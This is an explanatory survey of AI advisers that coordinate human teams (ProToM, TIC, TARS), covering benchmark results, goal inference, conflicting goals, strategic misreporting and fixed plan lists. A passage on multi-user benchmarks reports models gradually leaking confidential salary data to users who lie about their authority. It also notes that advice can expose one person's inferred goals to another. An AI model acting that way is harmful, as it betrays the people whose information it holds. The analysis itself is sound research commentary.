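| Both players finished, with the most successful language models | 95% (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 95% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
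| Speed-up with ProToM (± standard error) | 0.52 ± 0.17 | 1.17 ± 0.38 |
| Speed-up with a leading language model | 0.16 ± 0.14 (o3) | 0.20 ± 0.20 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Messages per game from ProToM | 0.70 | 0.81 |

ProToM's success rate is hardly different from those of the best models, since 95% means one failure in 20 or 21 games. ProToM was clearly faster in the kitchen. In the gem game, its speed lead over o3 is within about 1.6 standard errors and could be partly luck, but it sent significantly fewer messages than any of the models. It averaged 0.70 messages per game over 20 games, or 14 in total. Help was useful or necessary in 14 of the scenarios, and ProToM sent nothing in the other six.

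The size of ProToM's speed-up depends partly on the game's time limit, which is arbitrary. When help is necessary, a pair without advice can't finish, so their game presumably counts as lasting until the limit of 80 steps in the gem game or 100 in the kitchen. A longer limit would have increased the speed-up without any change in ProToM's advice.

The gem game was also well suited to inferring goals. Its simulated players used the planner of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, and Bortoletto and colleagues built their adviser for this game on code from the same project, so the players probably behaved much as ProToM predicted. The oracle did no better than ProToM in this game, which suggests that ProToM seldom got a goal wrong when it mattered.

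In the kitchen, the oracle did somewhat better than ProToM when help was useful or necessary, but the difference could have been due to chance. When no help was needed, it sent more messages than ProToM and slowed the players down. Its thresholds were chosen for an adviser that was less certain of people's goals, so with perfect knowledge of those goals it interrupted too often. Anyone who improves ProToM's goal inference would have to choose the thresholds again.

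### The comparison with language models dates from 2025

The seven models were o3, o4-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro from Google, and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B. Each received the rules, a picture of the current scene, the players' recent actions and the same list of possible messages that ProToM had. The researchers asked each model to infer both players' goals, then choose a message or send none.

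In one kitchen game, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both got the players' goals wrong and suggested that Bob pass items nobody needed. o3 also mistakenly judged that Bob was close to a plate. In a gem game, o3 did get Bob to unlock the right door, but needed more messages than ProToM. Bortoletto and colleagues blame the models' poor planning and their unreliable inferences about what people want and believe.

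A third explanation is that the two kinds of adviser had different tools. ProToM has thresholds tuned for each game and a planner that calculates how many steps each message would save. The models had to judge distances from a picture. A model that could call the same planner might have done much better, but the baselines did not include one.

In the abstract of their July 2026 version, Bortoletto and colleagues still describe the seven models as state of the art, but all of them are now old. Three papers from 2026 give some idea of what has changed.

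*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can act on what their partners know. Several model-controlled agents share a simulated house, each with private information and a limited number of messages. On the standard tasks, o3 succeeded in 12.5% of attempts, GPT-5.4 in 17.5% and a Gemini Flash model in 42.5%. On a harder set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered 45% of direct questions about their partners' knowledge. The researchers generated the hard tasks largely from examples that recent models had failed, which makes the zero weaker evidence against the models. Still, an adviser needs to be able to choose a useful action as well as know what a partner believes, and these are separate skills.

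In *DuoCook* (Jiao, Regmi and colleagues, 2026), a single model controls both cooks in a kitchen it sees from above. GPT-6 Astra completed 35% of orders, compared with 21% for a scripted player that knew where everything was and only 9% for Claude Opus 5. About 15% of GPT-6 Astra's commands named the wrong place or an impossible action, so misreading the scene may still be a problem. But all of the models ran at a low reasoning setting. A model that controls both cooks also has no goals to infer, so the test covers the planning half of ProToM's job but not goal inference.

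In the third paper, *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to combine the approaches. The team, which includes two of ProToM's designers, found that language models alone were not good enough at inferring goals, while methods that rely on explicit planning were more accurate but slow. They trained small models to infer goals in a single pass. During training, a model proposes several possible goals with probabilities and gets a higher reward when those goals make the person's actions likely. MindZero infers goals for a helper that acts for one person, but an adviser could use the same kind of inference.

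None of these results shows how a current model would do at ProToM's own task. The 2025 comparison is good evidence that ProToM beat the models available at the time, but weak evidence that a planner-based adviser would beat the models of late 2026.

### The study with nine pairs of people

Bortoletto and colleagues tested ProToM on pairs of people, whereas each of Socratic's players had a robot partner. The 18 participants, aged 19 to 31, were a mix of paid university students and unpaid volunteers. Each of the nine pairs played six games in the kitchen, in random order: two with ProToM, two with GPT-4o and two with no adviser. Players could see their own room and recipe, but not the other player's recipe. Messages appeared in a pop-up box, and players were free to ignore them.

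The researchers chose GPT-4o because it was fast. On average, o3 took 49 seconds per time step, so a game that reached the 100-step limit would have lasted over 80 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen were quick enough, but in early trials they sent so many messages that people tended to ignore them all.

| | ProToM | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which both players finished | 100% | 66% |
| Speed-up compared with no adviser | 0.75 ± 0.17 | −0.28 ± 0.11 |
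| Messages per game | 1.27 | 1.50 |
| Messages that players ignored, in total | 5 | 10 |

A speed-up of 0.75 means that games took about 43% less time than without an adviser. With GPT-4o as the adviser, they took about 39% longer, even though it sent only one or two messages per game. A bad suggestion can waste time by sending a cook across the kitchen for something nobody needs.

With two games per pair, each adviser had 18 games. If the games were independent, a difference between 18 successes and 12 would arise by chance about one time in 50. Games by the same pair are not really independent, so the evidence is a little weaker than that.

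Players also rated each adviser on a seven-point scale for how helpful its messages were, whether their content and number were appropriate, how clear the explanations were, and whether it seemed to understand the players' goals. ProToM scored significantly higher on all four. Before rating, players saw the other person's recipe and all the messages sent to both players. This let them judge advice that only their partner had received, but it also meant they knew whether the advice had been right. They may have rated a message that confused them during the game more favorably after seeing the reason for it.

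Help was useful or necessary in all six scenarios, so the study didn't test whether ProToM leaves people alone when they are doing fine, as it mostly did in the simulations. Because GPT-4o was the only other adviser, the study also can't show whether people would do as well with a simpler rule, such as telling each cook what the other is making.

### What ProToM still assumes

ProToM needs a complete list of the goals people might have. Bortoletto and colleagues fix each kitchen's layout and recipes in a file before the game starts, with only three recipes to tell apart. If Bob were making a soup, which isn't on the list, ProToM might tell Alice to pass him lettuce. MindZero's models propose goals instead of choosing from a list, which may eventually relax this requirement. ProToM also assumes each person keeps the same goal throughout the game, so its inferences would go wrong if a cook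 changed recipes halfway.

Like TIC, ProToM observes the whole scene. Much of its value in the kitchen comes from this, since it can tell Alice about a tomato that Bob needs and can't see. Outside a game, it would need cameras or other sensors. People with a common task may accept these as part of the job, but people who merely work in the same place have less reason to let a system watch them and guess their goals.

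The calculation also assumes that everyone follows the advice. Unlike Socratic's trial, the human study can be used to check this assumption. ProToM sent about 23 messages in 18 games (1.27 per game), and players ignored five, so they acted on at most 78%. In the worked case, a 78% chance that Bob agrees would reduce the expected saving from 4.8 steps to 3.7, which is still enough to justify the message.

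Even if Bob agrees, the saving depends on what Alice does. ProToM sends its message only to Bob, so in a kitchen with separate rooms, Alice may set off to fetch the item herself before she sees that he has brought it.

An adviser that infers people's goals from their actions also has to account for its own influence on those actions. If Bob picks up the red key because of the adviser's message, his action isn't evidence of which gem he wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' robot avoids a similar problem by ignoring its own actions when it infers a person's goal. Otherwise, it might stand still and then infer from this that the person didn't need help.

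### Asking one person to lose time for another

ProToM adds both people's steps into one score, which brings back something like TIC's shared reward even though the two people want different things. A step counts the same whether Bob or Alice takes it. In the gem game, where the threshold φ is 0, ProToM could therefore advise Bob to take 15 extra steps to save Alice 16. The threshold sets a minimum joint gain but doesn't limit how much one person can lose.

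The experiments don't measure this loss. If a game lasts until both players have finished, Bob's detour in the worked case shortens it from 30 steps to 18 when Alice wants the blue gem. That is a speed-up of 0.67, even though Bob took 80% longer to reach his own gem.

The case for making such requests is that helping means accepting some inconvenience for someone else's benefit. Holding a door takes a moment and may spare somebody a long walk, and most people don't mind being asked. When help is necessary, one person's small delay lets the other finish a task they otherwise couldn't. An adviser that suggested only what benefited both people would miss these cases. Bob can also refuse, and if the two meet often, he will sometimes need a door opened himself, so both may benefit over time.

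The objection is that neither of them agreed to the exchange. Members of a rescue team have accepted a common aim, and a message that sends one of them on a longer route serves that aim, but Bob has accepted no such aim. Steps may also be a poor measure of what he gives up, because eight steps matter more to somebody who is late. Favours may not even out either, since a person who works near the keys will get more requests than anybody else, and the formula doesn't count how many they have already granted. Adding up steps is itself a choice about how to weigh the two people's interests, and a designer could choose differently.

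The players' good ratings don't answer the question. Losing a minute in an hour-long study matters very little, and the ratings compare ProToM with GPT-4o but don't compare people who gave help with those who received it. People are more generous with steps in a game than with time at work, where they may also find it harder to ignore suggestions from a system their employer installed.

ProToM's explanations make its advice harder to refuse than necessary, because they state the benefit to the other person but not the extra work for the helper. They also reveal the other person's apparent goal, which is harmless when that goal is making a salad but might not be when colleagues are competing for the same promotion. To work out the total, ProToM already has to estimate that the detour will take Bob eight extra steps and save Alice sixteen, so it could easily include both numbers in the message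 and let Bob decide for himself.

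## What happens to these methods when the team has no shared goal

ProToM infers a separate goal for each person, but it adds their steps together to decide what to recommend. Most of the other advisers don't have to combine goals, because their designers assume that the team has only one.

### Where the shared goal enters

| System | What represents the team's goal | How the adviser uses it |
|---|---|---|
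| TIC and Socratic | the shared reward, *R* | recommends the intents with the highest expected total |
| TARS | one condition for success | sends messages when the risk of missing it passes a limit |
| ATOMIC | five qualities of teamwork, added together | sends the prompt that should raise the total most |

The ASIST programme then judged ATOMIC and its rivals partly by each team's mission score, which is also a single number for three people.

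Seo and colleagues consider TIC most relevant to teams with no hierarchy, and Pynadath and Tambe rule out private goals.

Designers have good reasons to assume a shared goal, because it defines the best advice. If both flood rescuers want to save as many people as possible, the best pair of intents is the one that saves the most. A shared goal also lets the adviser measure a mistake, as TIC does with regret, the reward the team stands to lose by carrying on as it is. If the rescuers wanted different things, each would have a separate regret, and a message that reduced one could increase the other. People also have a reason to listen to an adviser that works toward their goal, and no reason to mislead it.

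Without a shared goal, an AI adviser may treat a disagreement as a misunderstanding. According to MIT AeroAstro, TARS intervenes when team members' plans are incompatible. Correcting their beliefs works if, for example, a firefighter doesn't know where an officer is going, but not if they both know everything and still want to go to different places.

### Two people and two plans

Suppose Ana and Ben, two marine biologists, share a boat for a day. Plan P is to spend the whole day at the reef that Ana studies, where Ben can collect a few samples. Plan Q is to split the day between the reef and the estuary that Ben studies. If they can't agree, they stay near the harbour, where neither will find much. The numbers below show how much each of them values each outcome.

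| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worse-off person | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Plan Q | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| No agreement | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

An adviser that maximizes the sum recommends P. One that does the best it can for whoever is worse off recommends Q.

The last column uses the Nash bargaining solution, which multiplies the two people's gains over what they would get without an agreement and picks the option with the largest product. Under P, Ana gains 8 and Ben gains 1, so the product is 8. Under Q, each gains 3, so the product is 9 and the adviser recommends Q. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that applied economists commonly assume this solution when they model wage bargaining or negotiations between health care providers and insurers.

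Now divide all of Ana's numbers by ten.

| | Ana | Ben | Sum | Worse-off person | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Plan Q | 0.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 |
| No agreement | 0.2 | 2 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0 × 0 = 0 |

Dividing Ana's numbers by ten does not change her choices. She still prefers P to Q and Q to the harbour, and she would accept the same gambles among them. But the sum is now higher for Q, and the worst-off rule now selects P. Only the Nash product still gives the same answer, because both products are divided by ten.

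### Why watching people doesn't settle it

An adviser could try to learn Ana's and Ben's numbers from what they do, using inverse reinforcement learning. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that many different rewards can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. One way to produce such rewards is positive linear scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number, as in the second table.

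It might seem that people's mistakes would reveal the scale, since they should be more careful when more is at stake. A common model of imperfect choice, the Boltzmann-rational policy, works like this:

P(*a* | *s*) ∝ exp(β × A(*s*, *a*))

Here A(*s*, *a*) is the value of action *a* minus the value of the best action in state *s*, so it is zero or negative, and β is how reliably the person chooses good actions. Suppose Ana has two options, and one is better by 2. If β is 1, she picks the better one 88% of the time. If the difference is 0.2 and β is 10, she also picks it 88% of the time. Her behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the difference, so an observer can't tell whether she cares a lot about the difference or is just good at choosing.

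A designer could fix the scale by assuming that β is the same for everyone. But if Ana is an experienced sailor who rarely takes a wrong turn, the algorithm would then infer that she cares more than Ben does, and an adviser that maximized the sum would give her wishes more weight because she is skilled.

This ambiguity doesn't matter for an assistant to one person. Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. Ana's best plan for herself is P on either scale, but the choice of scale matters once the adviser adds her reward to Ben's. The algorithms that infer separate rewards for three chefs in a kitchen would have the same problem if an adviser used their results to decide which chef should help another.

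Designers can choose a scale by convention. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) assumes in one model that each person's values for all the options add up to 1. In the boat example, this gives P a score of 0.89 and Q 0.79. Another convention sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1, which gives P 1.33 and Q 1.38. Both conventions treat Ana and Ben alike, and dividing Ana's numbers by ten changes neither result, but they lead to different recommendations. Choosing between them means deciding how much each person's wishes should count, which designers can't learn from recordings of people's behaviour.

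The Nash product avoids the problem of scale, but it depends heavily on what happens without an agreement. Suppose Ana could do useful work near the harbour, so that the last row gives her 4 instead of 2. The product is then 6 × 1 = 6 for P and 1 × 3 = 3 for Q, so the adviser recommends P, which Ana prefers, because she has less to lose if there is no agreement. This may be how people really bargain, but it isn't obviously fair. The adviser would also have to know what would happen without an agreement, and recordings of people who reached one don't show that.

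*Rational Bargaining* raises a different objection. If two people both want an item they can't divide, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for it, although it would not choose to give the item to either person outright. The paper argues that a rational decision-maker would randomize only between outcomes it was indifferent between. The same thing happens on the boat. A lottery with a 45% chance of P and a 55% chance of Q has a Nash product of about 11, higher than that of either plan. An adviser using this rule would therefore prefer the lottery to Q, and 45% of the time it would end up recommending P, which it ranks below Q. If Ana and Ben went out every week, they could take turns instead, which most people would find sensible.

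Learning from past agreements doesn't solve the problem either. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) notes that human negotiators tend to anchor on the first offer, dislike losses, and often accept an early deal instead of looking for a better one. An adviser trained by imitation learning would copy these habits and learn what people usually settle for.

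Somebody therefore has to decide how to weigh people's interests. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, make this explicit for an assistant with several users. Their formula maximizes

*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

where *U*ᵢ measures how well an action serves user *i*, and *w*ᵢ is a weight that comes from outside the system. Separate rules can forbid some actions altogether, such as revealing a secret.

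Conflicting requests make the assistant's job harder even when the priorities are settled. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the assistant receives requests from people with different levels of authority and has to work out which to follow, then carry them out. Nearly all of the 26 models tested did worse when the requests conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when the requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. The researchers had fixed the order of priority so that each case had a correct answer, which means the benchmark doesn't test whether a model would choose fair weights itself.

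### When people have a reason to mislead the adviser

When advice depends on what people seem to want, they can gain by pretending to want something else. All three rules in the boat example can be manipulated this way.

- If the adviser maximizes the sum, Ben can claim that Q is worth 9 to him instead of 5. The sum for Q becomes 14, which beats 13 for P.
- If it helps the worse-off person, Ana can claim that Q is worth only 2.5 to her. P then looks better for whoever is worse off.
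- If it uses the Nash product, Ana can claim that Q is worth 4 to her. The product for Q falls from 9 to 6, so P wins with 8.

Even well-designed rules have this problem. A second paper titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to robots that learn from several people. If people's preferences can take any form, the only rules under which nobody needs to think about strategy are ones that allow just two outcomes, ones that let a single person choose, and random mixtures of these. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which covers people rating a language model's answers, defines a weaker standard under which people may gain by misreporting their preferences, but only up to a small limit, ε.

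People can also mislead an adviser that only watches them. Suppose a program observes how Ana and Ben each spend their time when they take the boat out alone, and plans their joint trips to match the average. Ana spends 80% of her time at the reef, while Ben wants to spend 40% of the joint trips there. If he acts naturally and spends 40% of his solo time at the reef, the program plans for 60%. If he stays away from the reef while the program is watching, it plans for the 40% he wants.

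Fickinger and colleagues show that a computer can quickly find the best such deception for a widely used type of learning algorithm. Whether deception helps depends on how much people disagree. In simulations for the earlier paper, the researchers paired the same simulated person with two different partners. The person did best by behaving naturally when the partner's tastes overlapped with their own, but did better by acting deceptively when the partner wanted something entirely different.

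But Ben's deception requires him to give up trips to the reef that he would have enjoyed. Fickinger and colleagues prove that if people care enough about the direct results of what they do while the robot is watching, honesty is always their best strategy. Even if people care less than that, the direct results can still reduce manipulation. In a vote with three voters and three options, one third of the possible preferences were open to manipulation when voting had no direct consequences. This fell to one ninth when the direct consequences mattered as much as the result of the vote.

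This suggests that an adviser should trust actions that take more time or effort over those that take less. A rescuer who drives the wrong way to mislead TIC loses time that the rescue needs, but making a false statement in a meeting takes almost no effort. The protection weakens as the advice becomes more valuable, because wasting an hour today may then be worthwhile if it leads to better treatment for a year.

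Some evidence suggests that people do adapt to algorithms that learn from them. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues had 750 people listen to songs on a music player. Some read that the program learned mainly from "likes" and "dislikes", and others that it learned mainly from how long they listened. The first group used the two buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. Participants also behaved differently if they expected personal recommendations afterwards. In a survey, nearly half said that they adapt their behaviour on real platforms, and some said that they ignore things they like to avoid getting too many similar recommendations.

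These listeners were mostly trying to help the program serve them better, and nobody else lost anything by it. The experiment shows that people pay attention to what an algorithm learns from, but not that they would deceive one at a colleague's expense.

### An adviser that has to ask

An adviser could also ask people what they want, then recommend what each should do. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study when this can work. In their model, each person has private information, reports it to a mediator, receives a private recommendation and then decides what to do. The mediator has to allow for people who lie and then ignore the recommendation because they know it rests on their own lie.

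Their main example is a group of firms that set prices for similar products. A firm that makes a profit on each sale benefits when its rivals charge more, so it will tell the mediator whatever leads to higher prices at those rivals. The mediator can't pay firms to be honest, but it can offer them information about what their rivals are likely to do.

Whether this is enough depends on what private information the firms have. If it is about demand, the mediator can sometimes make honesty worthwhile. A firm's rivals charge more on average when it reports strong demand, but only a firm that reports weak demand can learn extra information, namely that all its rivals have weak demand too, which helps it set its price. This works only if the weakest possible demand is far enough below the average. If the private information is about costs, no such arrangement works, however the costs are distributed.

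When mediation works in this model, it never leaves anyone worse off on average than no communication would. But if sharing information could raise the total benefit, the mediator always achieves less than it could if it knew the truth, because keeping people honest uses up some of that benefit.

These results come from a mathematical model in which each person wants to do more when the others do more, so they don't carry over directly to a kitchen or an operating room. But they show that an adviser can fail even if its calculations are perfect, because people have no reason to give it the information it needs.

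The pricing example also raises the question of who counts as part of the team. Dai and Merotto mention RealPage's software, which used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents. Such advice could benefit every landlord who receives it but harm their tenants, whose interests the calculation leaves out.

### When advice gives people away

A person who is honest with an adviser also has to trust it not to pass on what it learns. ProToM's explanations tell one cook what the other seems to be making. Even a recommendation without an explanation can reveal what a teammate wants. If the adviser tells Ben that Ana would accept Plan Q, he learns that she would rather compromise than stay in the harbour, and he can use this to bargain for more time at the estuary.

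Yang and colleagues tested whether language models can keep secrets while serving several people. Each model controlled access to confidential information, such as a salary database, and had to answer authorized users while refusing everyone else, including people who lied about their authority. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 out of 100 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorized users. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, with 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helpfulness.

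The users were simulated, and newer models may do better. But an adviser to a team has a harder job in one respect, because sensitive information doesn't always come with a list of who may see it, as a salary database does. Nobody has marked Ana's willingness to compromise as confidential, and she may not know that the adviser has inferred it.

### Teams that do share a goal

Many real teams have a shared goal. Everyone in an operating room wants the patient to recover, and both flood rescuers want to save lives. If everybody prefers the same plan, the sum, the worst-off rule and the Nash product all select it, whatever scale is used, and nobody gains by misleading the adviser. An employer can also settle some conflicts by deciding the team's purpose. Yang and colleagues caution that this authority should come from an explicit policy and that people should be able to contest the assistant's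 decisions, because a system that just obeys the most senior person could reinforce existing inequalities. Still, a shared reward is a reasonable starting point for the tasks that TIC's designers had in mind.

People who want the same outcome can disagree about how much risk to take. Suppose the rescuers can either save two people at the campsite for certain or try for four at the mall, with a 60% chance of reaching them in time. Going to the mall would save 2.4 people on average, so TIC would favour it. An officer could share the team's goal and still prefer to be sure of saving two. *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind* describes an artificial teammate that estimates its partner's attitude to risk. In simulations, it coordinated better with risk-sensitive partners than a teammate that assumed they were rational. TARS can't represent two members who disagree about risk, because Zhang gave it a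 single limit for the whole team.

Team members can also disagree about who does the work. In Cleanup, where one person can carry each bag, the score depends only on how long the team takes. If the team finishes one step sooner when John carries three bags and Rob carries one, TIC rates that plan above an even split. This hardly matters in a single game, but a fast hospital porter could get the longest trips on every shift. The shared reward can depend on people's actions and the state of the task, so designers could add a penalty for uneven work. They would then have to decide how much delay to accept for a fair split, and the porters might disagree.

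Credit and blame also cause trouble. Pynadath and colleagues found that the ignored requests behind ATOMIC's "report drop" prompt correlated noticeably with the final score, so the team had a reason to want the message, but the player whose lapse it reported had a reason to avoid it. In an operating room, an adviser that suspects the trainee is about to give protamine too fast could tell either the trainee or the surgeon. Either message could protect the patient, but a trainee who expects the adviser to report every doubt to the surgeon may learn to hide their doubts.

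## What happens when plans, people or their response to advice change

Even when a team agrees on its goal, its members can act in ways the AI adviser didn't predict. The firefighter may find a boat, the officer may get new orders, or both may have changed their habits since the adviser learned them or stopped reading its messages. The main systems fix most of these factors before the task begins, but which ones they fix varies.

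| System | Intents or plans | Goal | How people behave | How people respond to advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC and Socratic | a finite list of intents, between which people can switch | one shared reward | as in recordings made before the task | each person accepts a recommendation with a fixed probability |
| EPike and TARS | a plan library, and a list of beliefs people might hold about it | one condition for success | they do what seems feasible to them | as the model of their beliefs specifies |
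| ProToM | no list of plans, because a planner works out the steps to each goal | one unchanging goal per person, from a finite list | they head for their goals fairly efficiently | everyone follows it |
| ATOMIC | no list of plans | five qualities of teamwork | according to links that the designers set by hand | each prompt tends to improve particular qualities |

TIC allows for people changing their minds. If an officer gives up on bridge 1 and heads for the campsite, the filter will track the change, but only because the campsite is already on its list of possible intents. Seo and colleagues assume a known, finite set of intents to keep the calculation manageable.

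### A plan that isn't on the list

Suppose the firefighter has found a boat and turns down a track to the water. The adviser knows of two intents, bridge 1 and bridge 2, and considers them equally likely. Firefighters heading for bridge 1 take this track by mistake 5% of the time, and those heading for bridge 2 take it 1% of the time. The probability of bridge 1 becomes

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 83%.

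The adviser now assigns a fairly high probability to an intent the firefighter doesn't have. Neither intent on its list explains the turn well, but Bayes' rule compares only those two, and bridge 1 explains the turn better than the other bridge does. A second move with the same probabilities would raise the probability of bridge 1 to 96%, even though the firefighter is getting further from both bridges.

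The denominator is the probability the model gave this turn before it happened. It was only 3%, which is a warning, but the division discards that information. One way to use it is to add an intent called "unknown". Suppose "unknown" starts at 10%, and a person with an unknown plan is equally likely to take any of the four directions at the junction, so the turn has a probability of 0.25 under that intent.

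| Intent | Starting probability | Probability of the turn | After the turn | After a second move like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge 1 | 45% | 0.05 | 43% | 15% |
| bridge 2 | 45% | 0.01 | 9% | 1% |
| unknown | 10% | 0.25 | 48% | 84% |

After one turn, the adviser cannot tell whether the firefighter has made a mistake or is following a new plan, which is reasonable because firefighters sometimes take wrong turns. If the firefighter turns round and makes a move that has a probability of 0.8 when heading for bridge 1 and 0.2 when heading for bridge 2, the probability of "unknown" falls back to 25% and that of bridge 1 rises to 72%.

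This method only detects plans that look odd. If somebody has moved the boat beside bridge 1, driving to the boat looks like an ordinary trip to the bridge, so the first move towards it cuts the probability of "unknown" from 10% to 5%. Designers also have little to guide their choice of the starting probability and the 0.25, because recordings of known plans can't show how often people will invent new ones.

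Anschel and Keren (2026), in *WoRD*, tested what happens when a list of possible destinations omits the true one. Their program learns from data how people, vehicles or robots typically move towards a destination, then infers where one of them is going. In a small simulated world, its predictions became uncertain when the true destination was missing from the list. An older program, which runs a separate tracking filter for each listed destination, picked a wrong one with high confidence.

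An uncertain prediction is safer than a confident wrong one, but it is harder to interpret. WoRD's probabilities still have to add up to 100% across the listed destinations, so an even split could mean that it is too early to tell or that the true destination isn't listed. The uncertainty also helps only if the adviser takes it into account. TIC's value-based strategy acts on the most likely combination of intents even when its probability is low, so it might still send the same message, while the confidence-based strategy would not send it.

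### Longer lists and changing goals

An adviser that lists goals instead of plans avoids part of the problem. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) contrasts plan libraries with methods that use a planner to work out, when needed, how somebody might reach each goal. If the planner allowed for boats, the adviser could recognise the crossing as a way to the mall, even if nobody had written that plan down. ProToM works this way, but its goals still come from a list.

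Other researchers have made the list of possible goals easier to change. *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments* (2025) describes a version of the problem in which a program first learns about an environment, then receives a set of possible goals and some behaviour to interpret, and later receives new sets of goals. The paper supplies software for testing such programs. *GRAML* (2025) gives the example of a robot that must recognise which dish somebody is cooking. The robot's program learns to place sequences of actions close together if they serve the same goal. To add a dish, the program needs an example of somebody making it. It can then match new behaviour to the nearest example without full retraining. WoRD takes each destination as a pair of coordinates, so it can also accept new destinations without retraining.

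In all of these, somebody has to tell the program about the new goal. Anschel and Keren consider noticing a new goal to be the main remaining obstacle for WoRD. A language model could suggest goals, but *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the task as choosing from a finite set that contains the true goal. MindZero's models do propose goals, which makes them a better starting point for an adviser that might encounter a new one.

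A change from one listed goal to another is easier to handle. Bortoletto and colleagues update ProToM's estimates as if each goal were permanent. Suppose a cook makes five moves that are each four times as likely for the tomato dish as for the onion dish, then switches to onion and makes moves that favour onion just as strongly. ProToM's formula would take five of those moves to return to even odds. For intents, TIC's filter allows for a switch at every step. With a 5% chance of switching per step, the estimate in this example would favour onion after two moves.

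A change in the team's purpose would be more serious. If the officer's commander decided that the flood was too dangerous and ordered both vehicles back, TIC's reward would still count only people rescued, so the adviser would keep recommending bridges and treat the retreat as a serious mistake.

### Ask, wait or replan

If an adviser infers that a team may be following an unlisted plan, it has to choose what to do without knowing the plan's value. TIC's learned model covers only the listed intents, so the designers would have to guess a value for an "unknown" intent.

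Suppose the officer is waiting at bridge 2, and the adviser can send a message telling the firefighter to go there. If the firefighter is heading for bridge 1, the message saves three more people. If the firefighter has a boat, the message stops a useful crossing, and two fewer people are saved. When the adviser's list includes only the bridges, the expected gain from the message is 0.83 × 3, or about 2.5 people. When the list also includes "unknown", the expected gain is 0.43 × 3 − 0.48 × 2, or about 0.3.

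If the adviser asks first and gets a true answer, it can send the recommendation only when it helps, which raises the expected gain to 1.3, minus whatever the delay loses. Asking is therefore better than recommending at once if the delay loses less than about one rescue. EPike can ask questions, but they concern the rules and choices already in its model, so no answer could reveal a boat. The adviser would need to ask an open question, such as "Where are you going?", and understand the reply. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* points out that earlier research generally assumes an observer that can't act to improve what it sees, and an adviser that never asks is limited in the same way.

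Waiting interrupts nobody, and one more move may be enough, since a second odd move raises "unknown" to 84%. Waiting makes sense while the firefighter can still turn back easily, but less so if it leaves the officer standing idle at bridge 2.

Replanning may change the advice for somebody else. If the boat can reach the mall, the firefighter needs no correction, but the officer should stop waiting and go to the campsite. To work this out, the adviser needs information about what a boat can do, which the original model left out. *ToMCAT* (2025) describes an artificial teammate that measures how far events have departed from its plan and makes a new plan when the gap is large enough. An adviser could use the same test to decide when to replan, but it couldn't start on the new plan immediately, as the teammate can, because it would first have to explain the plan to people who are busy with the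 old one.

An adviser that can't do any of this could still report a fact, such as "The fire engine has left the road and is at the water." That is true whatever the firefighter intends, and the officer may be able to guess the rest.

### Why designers accept a fixed list

One reason is that considering more possibilities takes more computation. For a team of three, doubling each person's list of intents would give TIC eight times as many combinations to evaluate. EPike's computation also grows quickly with the number of rules that people may disagree about. Generating new hypotheses during the task therefore conflicts with reducing computation, and MIT AeroAstro reports both as aims for TARS.

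A fixed list of plans also makes it possible to define failure, which Zhang and Williams need to do for EPike and Zhang needs to do for the risk limit in TARS. If the team can invent plans, an action that rules out every listed plan might be the start of a good new one, so the adviser could not determine when the task had failed.

An adviser with an open list of intents can also explain any move after the fact by inventing an intent to fit it. It could explain the firefighter's turn perfectly with "go down this track", then invent another intent for the next move. Such explanations wouldn't help it predict what the firefighter will do next. Any system that proposes new plans therefore needs to favor the ones it already knows.

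How much a fixed list of methods matters depends on the task. There are few acceptable ways to give protamine, so a trainee who uses an unlisted method is probably making a mistake, and an adviser should treat it as a warning. In a flood, however, people may have good reasons to improvise.

### When recordings no longer describe the team

A model learned from recordings can capture habits that a planner would miss. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who always walks to the grocery store through a park to the north, although a route that starts eastward is just as short. If this person sets off to the east, they are probably going to work, but a program that only searches for efficient routes can't distinguish that trip from one to the store.

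Elhadad and colleagues reproduced this situation in a simulated grid. They trained a separate imitation policy for each of two goals, with seven example runs per goal. Their programs identified the goal perfectly after seeing 20 to 40% of a new run. A program that had learned efficient routes by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This result favours TIC's approach over ProToM's, at least when people have strong habits and recordings exist.

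The advantage lasts only while people's habits don't change. If the park closes, the walk to the grocery store starts to look like the walk to work, and the learned model will make wrong predictions with high confidence. Elhadad and colleagues tested only environments that stay the same and left larger changes to future work.

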